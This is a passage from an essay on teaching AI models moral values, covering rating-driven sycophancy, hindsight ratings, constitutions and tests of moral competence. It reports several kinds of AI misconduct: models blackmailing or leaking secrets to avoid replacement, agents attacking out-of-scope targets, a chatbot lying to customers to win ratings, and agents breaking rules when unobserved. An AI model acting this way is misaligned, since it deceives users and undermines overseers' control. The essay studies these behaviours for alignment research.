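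They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse the person's actions and another to disapprove of them. Afterwards, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of participants in the non-flattering condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent in the flattering one.

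People nevertheless preferred the flattering answers. Across the three experiments, they rated these answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, and they were more willing to come back for advice. Many described the flattering chatbot as objective or honest. The comparison chatbot disapproved, so some people may have disliked its criticism more than they liked the flattery. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, so they don't show how many relationships suffered.

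On the forecast account, this kind of flattery does harm in two ways. People give high ratings to advice that misleads them, and a reward model can learn from those ratings. The advice also makes people less likely to talk to the person they hurt, whose reaction might have corrected them. They may then rate more advice while still holding the same mistaken view of what happened.

Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on their participants' ratings, but Shapira and colleagues examined how such training could make flattery more common. Suppose a chatbot corrects a user's false belief 80 percent of the time and agrees with it 20 percent of the time. If agreeing answers all score 1 point higher than corrections and β is 3, it will agree 83 percent of the time after training. If corrections score 1 point higher, it will agree only about 1 percent of the time. Training makes the higher-scoring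 answer more common, but only if the chatbot sometimes gave that answer before training.

A majority of raters who prefer agreement isn't always enough to produce this effect. Imagine that an agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections by 60 to 40, but loses to a tenth, unusually convincing one by 99 to 1. The average gap is:

(9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10 ≈ −0.09

The corrections therefore score slightly higher on average, and gentle training would make the chatbot agree less.

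To find out how often scores favour agreement in practice, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers had a chatbot write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. They also show how to subtract just enough from the scores of agreeing answers to cancel the effect, but this requires knowing which of the user's beliefs are false. Anyone can look that up for factual questions, but a user who asks about a quarrel between colleagues is trying to find out whether their beliefs about it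 are false.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) doubt that people generally teach models to flatter. They point out that many users are right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate. They examined three collections of human ratings, and used an AI model to judge how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The last column of the table covers only mistaken claims about morality or relationships, and gives the share of choices in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

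| Collection of ratings | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference for mistaken moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in Community Alignment it almost disappears, which counts against the idea that all human ratings reward flattery. But even a weak preference can have a large effect in training. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer in HH-RLHF won 59 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.35. If the answers didn't differ in any other way, training with β at 3 would turn an even split into 74 percent agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues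 also note that cases where users were right could teach a model that agreement earns a high score in general.

The last column suggests that who does the rating matters a great deal. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who vote on answers to their own questions, strongly favoured answers that agreed with them when they were wrong about a moral matter. Similarly, Shapira and colleagues predicted that people who rate answers to their own questions will produce more flattering models than independent raters, because they share the mistakes in the question. The three collections differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the choice of rater explains the difference. But the result fits Greene's requirement of a good trainer, because someone in the middle of a quarrel is badly placed to teach others who is right.

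Ratings aren't the only source of flattery, so a company could collect perfect ratings and still produce a model that flatters people. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether language models flatter people before any training on ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

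### Ratings after the outcome

Raters may misjudge advice because they don't yet know how it will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called hindsight simulation. After the chatbot gives its advice, a second AI model simulates what the user does and how it turns out, and the rater sees this before giving a verdict. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and it would be wrong to let people come to harm just to collect their opinions.

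They tested the idea with a chatbot that helps people shop. It could see the full details of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The true utility was −1 if the customer bought a product that lacked what they needed, and 0 if they bought nothing. A suitable product had a utility of 1 if it was the cheapest suitable one, and less if it cost more. In training, a large language model played both the customer and the rater.

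When the chatbot was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to tell customers what they hoped to hear. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three televisions had it, but the chatbot claimed that two did. A chatbot trained with simulated hindsight said correctly that none did.

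Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of the two chatbots. Participants gave one rating after deciding whether to buy and another after buyers learned whether the product met their needs. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
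| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people liked the two chatbots almost equally, so a company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. This is the same problem as in the invented example of the angry colleague, but with real customers.

The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate to help. A chatbot can raise an immediate rating by giving the customer false hopes, because the rating depends on what the customer expects. It can't improve a simulated outcome this way, even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the simulation is based on the facts about the products rather than the chatbot's claims about them.

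*Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from its users' reactions, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and mixing in verified outcomes where they exist. Both conditions are easy to meet when the question is whether a television has 8K resolution, but much harder when the user wants advice about a dying friend's letters, or about anything else where nobody finds out whether the advice was right.

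Hindsight also corrects only the forecast, not the reward. Suppose the man exposes his colleague at the team meeting, and she is humiliated and leaves the company. If he gets her job, he may rate the advice even higher a year later than he did on the day. A simulation that showed him all of this in advance would have the same effect, unless he cared what happened to her.

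## Which way of teaching values each account favours

Seeing how advice turned out can't make a rater care about the colleague who lost her job. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton suggests that a machine should learn as children do, by predicting people, working with them and modelling their interests. This proposal doesn't make any one person's verdict the standard. In his view, designers should neither program moral principles into a machine nor have it align itself with the preferences of the people it meets, because children don't acquire ethical competence in either way.

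He objects to programmed principles partly because philosophers still disagree about the fundamental ones. Even if they agreed on a principle, a machine would still have to know what counts as a harm, or when a promise no longer binds. The philosopher W. D. Ross listed basic duties but held that they can conflict and that no strict rule determines which matters more. People have to settle such conflicts by intuition, which a machine with only the list would lack.

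Preferences are no better as a target, because people can be wrong about what is right and even about their own good. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Railton points out that average moral opinion was very different 200 or 300 years ago, and that today's could probably be improved too. He also imagines a machine caring for an elderly man who asks it not to tell anyone about a worrying change it has detected in his vital signs. Railton wants the machine to consider whether keeping the secret is in the man's interest, rather than simply adopt his wishes.

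### Learning as an apprentice

Railton imagines a machine that spends many hours watching people and predicting what they will do, first in the next instant, then over the next second and minute. To predict well, it has to work out their goals and beliefs. Another program could try to distinguish the machine's predictions from human ones, which would push the machine to improve. The machine would also take part in shared tasks. For example, a self-driving car in a crowded parking lot during the holidays could learn when to push forward and when to give way. Railton wants such machines to stay somewhat uncertain about their goals, and to question them if they find evidence of harm.

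Language models already do something like watching people, since they learn by predicting human text. But a swindler also predicts people well, and he lacks sympathy. Railton doesn't think a machine needs feelings to make up for that lack. It could estimate what other people want and give their goals weight in their own right when it compares possible actions. Prediction won't supply that weight, so a designer would have to. Railton's learner would therefore start with something close to a moral principle after all, though one much less detailed than a code of conduct. The designer could also improve on human nature by making the machine count all the harm it causes, whereas the slaveholder felt only 2 percent of the harm he caused.

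It is less clear who would correct the machine's errors. Suppose it tells the elderly man's doctor about the change, and the man gives it an angry rating. If it learns from the rating, it will keep his secrets in future. If it learns from what then happens to his health, it will find out whether the warning was justified and can adjust how readily it warns. Neither signal shows whether he was entitled to keep the matter private. The machine would need criticism from people who understand that issue better than it does.

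Railton expects people and machines to criticise each other, and he hopes for machines that are at least as likely as people to be right. But when they disagree, somebody has to decide who is mistaken. The interviewer asked how to weigh the possible benefits of a machine that can disagree with us against the danger of one that has learned badly, and Railton replied, "Wish I had an answer." He accepts the risk because machines with no moral independence would be "very willing servants" of malicious people.

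### Does ethics come with intelligence?

If designers could add ethics to a finished intelligence, someone else could remove it without making the machine less capable. Railton hopes that removing it would be difficult, because he thinks ethical sensitivity and general intelligence develop from the same root. Part of his evidence is research finding that psychopaths have poor attention and impulse control and are bad at foreseeing harm to themselves as well as to others, contrary to their popular image as brilliant, controlled planners.

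Railton admits that manipulative people can be intelligent and do well for themselves. He replies that they exploit communities of trust that people like them could not have built. In the same way, self-driving cars that shared their driving data would learn faster than cars that each kept it for their own advantage.

The cars show that a group gains from cooperation, but not that every capable member must be ethical. The psychopathy evidence shows that two kinds of deficit tend to occur together in people, and a single fault in development could cause both. AI researchers can change a model's values while leaving its abilities alone. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small OpenAI model to follow a set of rules that included avoiding harm and preferring certain cheeses. Its scores on science questions and on following instructions ended close to where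 they started.

More capable models provide stronger evidence against Railton's account. Khursheed and colleagues give two examples of models that knew a rule and broke it anyway. In one, agents built by OpenAI launched an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although their own reasoning had noted that this was out of scope. In the other, a Claude model went on attacking real targets and justified this by arguing that they were simulated.

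Railton could reply that nobody trained these models in the way he recommends, and that an agent nobody can trust is a poor partner in solving problems. But he expects skill at solving problems to develop together with ethical sensitivity. Attacking computer systems takes that skill, and in these cases it seems to have developed faster than the sensitivity.

Part of his claim may still be right. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) cites Railton for the idea that moral competence starts with picking out the features of a situation that matter. The paper tested eight models on this and found that irrelevant details changed how many features the models listed much more than they changed the moral content of the lists. So general ability may well bring the ability to notice what matters. But noticing the problem did not stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face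 from going ahead.

### Reasoning that can overrule habit

If Cushman and Greene are right about moral intuition, the main danger is that a machine will learn something like cached values, which work in familiar cases but mislead it in unfamiliar ones. Levine and colleagues describe ordinary chatbot training similarly, saying that the model is shown cases with verdicts and learns to give the verdict that fits the most similar case. Greene advises people to reason explicitly when a case is unfamiliar. Deliberative alignment applies this advice to machines by training them to reason about a request and the relevant policies before they answer.

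In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) compared a version of this method with one that first teaches a model what its principles are for. They tested the models in a fictional company, where each model handled email and discovered that it might be replaced. It could try to prevent this by, for example, leaking company secrets or putting an employee in danger. The training conversations contained no situations like this. The table shows how often two openly available models did something harmful.

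| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with explicit reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents explaining the principles, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

Explicit reasoning helped both models, but much less than the explanations did. With far more example conversations, the reasoning method nearly matched the explanations on Qwen3-32B.

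Reasoning can also end up justifying what a model has learned to do anyway. Khursheed and colleagues taught models rules against harm, then rewarded them for certain harmful answers. The models learned to give these answers, and 92 percent of the time they first produced reasoning that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34 percent for a model that had not learned the rules. Haidt compared people's moral reasoning to a lawyer defending a client, which fits these models well. Greene's remedy works only if the reasoning can change the answer, and rewarding only the answer does not encourage that.

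### Rules with reasons

If moral competence is knowledge of rules, developers should write the rules down, because a set of examples may fit several rules. Li and colleagues showed that the same examples can teach different values. They first trained one copy of a small model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a concern for affordability. They trained another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a preference for American things. Both copies then learned from the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed those cheese preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in areas such as art and transportation, while the second favoured pro-American positions in politics.

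The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a document that describes the values and behavior it wants from them. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), the first version, from May 2023, gave instructions that Claude had trouble applying to new situations. The new version, published in January 2026, relies much more on explanation. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) grant that clear rules make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate, and they keep a few that Claude must never break. Otherwise they prefer good judgment, and they try to give reasons for any rules they impose.

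Askell and colleagues worry that an unexplained rule might teach more than the rule itself. Suppose Claude learned always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this didn't help the person. It might come to see itself as something that cares more about protecting itself than about the person. They want Claude to understand most situations well enough to work out the rules itself. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) suggests that, in principle, a constitution based on judgment will also work better when society's norms change.

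Li and colleagues tested whether explaining rules helps by writing three versions of the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added reasons, and the third was as long as the second but had more detailed rules instead of reasons. With bare rules, models sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B's rate of doing this was 20 percent with bare rules, 12 percent with more detailed rules and 2 percent with reasons. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6, 2 and 0 percent. Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between bare and explained rules once later training rewarded breaking them, but their explanations appealed to America's interests, so they didn't test whether ethical reasons would have held up better.

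A model that understands a rule may still follow it only when someone is watching. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that current training encourages this, because trainers can penalise only the violations they notice. Suppose an agent earns 1 for finishing a task within the rules and 3 for finishing it by breaking them, but loses 5 if its trainers notice, which they would do one time in five. The average rewards are:

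Always obey: 1

Always break the rules: 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4

Break them only when nobody will notice: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6

Raising the penalty from 5 to 50 would stop an agent from always breaking the rules, but would make no difference to an agent that can tell when nobody will notice. The paper also argues that a real norm excludes some reasons altogether. An honest seller doesn't weigh the profit from a lie against the risk of being caught. A penalty only adds a reason against lying, which a large enough profit can outweigh. McDowell similarly held that, for a virtuous person, some reasons no longer count at all.

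Researchers can also train a model to act on the principles it states. *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that this made the model's behavior match its stated principles more closely, even for principles left out of the training. But a model can be perfectly consistent without being good, as in the paper's example of a model that says it refuses every request and then refuses them all.

### Character and example

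Philosophers in the virtue tradition would expect both rules and bare examples to fall short. Annas thinks a learner must understand what a teacher is doing, not just copy it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found something similar when trying to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from choosing blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional tests. They trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. The rate of harmful choices fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

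Human ratings were a poor guide here. The researchers also tried choosing examples with the reward model that Anthropic used for ordinary chatbot training, and these worked even worse than the plain examples. They think the reward model couldn't identify good behavior in such situations. Greene would call it a bad trainer for these cases.

Examples from a different kind of situation worked better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. It took 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the tests to reduce harmful choices by the same amount. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution better, the rate of harmful choices was 19 percent. Similarly, an apprentice learns little from a mediocre teacher, even one who does nothing plainly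 wrong.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, which together cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The researchers suspect that Claude had treated the tests as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. Claude made more harmful choices when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Since a person's kindness doesn't depend on their name, this is a reason to be cautious about calling the result character.

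### Norms that people could accept

Even a well-trained character reflects someone's idea of good character, and Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution itself. Contractualists would ask whether the people affected by the constitution could accept it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should follow norms suited to their roles, and that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate those norms. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant.

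On this view, preferences are evidence about what people value, but satisfying them isn't the goal. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI, so a system could satisfy them perfectly by first shaping what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories. If most users say they would enjoy it, adding up their preferences would favour building it, but the copyright holders could reasonably object, and a fair procedure might give them a veto.

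They also suggest giving more say about harmful content to the people it is most likely to harm, partly because those people tend to know more about its effects. Railton has the same reason to favour this. The enslaved people in Virginia had evidence about slavery that the slaveholder lacked, so a survey of slaveholders would have been poor training data no matter how many answered.

The two approaches may lead to different decisions about whether to keep the elderly man's secret. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant respects people's autonomy and doesn't try to optimise their lives, which favours keeping it. Railton's machine might tell the doctor. The man could settle the matter in advance if he were asked, while he is well, which signs the machine should report. He would then agree to a rule before fear of the doctor could affect his decision.

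When AI systems can't hold a real negotiation, Levine and colleagues want them to use the same shortcuts people use. Applying a rule takes little computation, but the rule may not fit an unusual case. Simulating a bargain takes more computation. Suppose a right decision is worth 10 and a wrong one 0, and that simulating a bargain gives the right decision 95 percent of the time but uses computation worth 1. Simulating a bargain is then worth 8.5 on average. If the rule is also right 95 percent of the time in ordinary cases, using it there is worth 9.5. If it is right only 60 percent of the time in unusual cases, using it there is worth 6, which is less than simulating a bargain.

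Levine and colleagues tested this with 240 cases in which an AI agent has to decide whether to break a rule. In one, the agent could open a protected file belonging to a research partner it can't reach. Models told to apply rules did well on easy cases and badly on hard ones. Models told to simulate a bargain did almost perfectly on both, but wrote the longest answers. When models first chose a method, they usually simulated a bargain only in hard cases. However, the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, based on what they thought the parties would agree to, so the near-perfect scores show that models can apply the theory but not that it is right.

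John's hook alone would never have emptied the lake, but a chatbot that advised thousands of anglers to use the same hook could. For a system used on that scale, the answer to "what would happen if everyone did this?" is an ordinary forecast that experience can test.

People who disagree can each use their own system if it affects only its owner. They most need to agree when a system seriously harms others, which is also when agreement is hardest to reach. In those cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that the parties will at least negotiate minimum safety standards, and they also allow for norms that people would agree to, even if they haven't. But a machine that simulated the fruit picker's bargain with the farmer would approve her very low wage unless its designers had first decided what a fair starting point is.

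### Telling competence from correct answers

Each of these methods might teach a model to give appropriate answers, but not to give them because of the considerations that matter. In *Nature* in 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues called the first moral performance and the second moral competence, and set out how researchers might tell them apart. A model that has read nearly every published dilemma, along with the commentary on it, can give appropriate answers by imitation.

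UAB Reporter (2026) describes their proposals in an interview with co-author Joshua May, who also reviewed Nichols's book. They recommend testing a model on new cases it can't have seen, including a strange one about artificial insemination within a family, and varying each case in ways that should matter and ways that shouldn't. For example, protecting a surprise party may justify lying to one's spouse, but the day of the week shouldn't affect the judgment. In an earlier study they cite, models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

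Other researchers have begun to test more than models' verdicts. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, assess whether a model identifies the relevant features, weighs them, connects them with moral reasons, reaches a coherent judgment and recognises when it needs more information. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, object that existing tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in *MoReBench*, examine how models reason. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes checking the structure of a model's moral judgments before deciding which moral views it should have.

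The stable lists of moral features from eight models are encouraging on these terms, but they show which features the models identify, not how the models act. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if competence also requires responsibility and concern for others, current models lack it.

The forecast account suggests also testing how a model responds to being wrong. Researchers could ask it whether the woman should cancel on her friend, then tell it that he was more hurt than it had predicted. A competent model should become more careful about other promises to friends, but it shouldn't change its advice in cases where nobody minds a broken promise. If they told it instead that most raters disagreed with its advice, it should look for a reason before changing it.

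### Where the recommendations conflict

Many of these methods work well together. Affected people can help write a constitution, its writers can explain their reasons, and stories and examples can show a model how to apply it. Li and colleagues got their best results by combining explanations with examples. Ratings given in hindsight can reveal when a rule produces bad outcomes, and the people it affects can then renegotiate it.

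The advice for emergencies is harder to reconcile. Greene trusts fixed reactions least in rare, extreme cases and would have people reason through those cases instead. Askell and colleagues want the firmest rules where mistakes would be worst, and want Claude to keep them even if it finds a convincing ethical argument for breaking them. For now, Askell and colleagues have the better case. In the footbridge case, we are told that the push will save five people, but a model usually can't check a claim like that, and someone who wants it to do harm has good reason to make one.

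Railton's wish for independent machines also conflicts with Anthropic's emphasis on human oversight, though less than it first seems. The constitution ranks not undermining appropriate oversight above ethics in general, because training may have given a model bad values. But it doesn't require blind obedience, so the elderly man's machine could refuse to hide his condition from the doctor, as long as it didn't try to stop the people responsible for it from switching it off.

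The conflict becomes serious when the overseers are wrong. If slaveholders in Virginia had built a machine that accepted their oversight, it would have gone on serving slavery. An independent machine that had learned right and wrong from their verdicts would probably have defended slavery too. It would have needed to learn from what happened to the enslaved people and to give their suffering full weight. Even then, an overseer whose order it refused would have needed a way to tell whether it had understood something he hadn't or had learned badly. Current tests of moral competence can't distinguish between the two.
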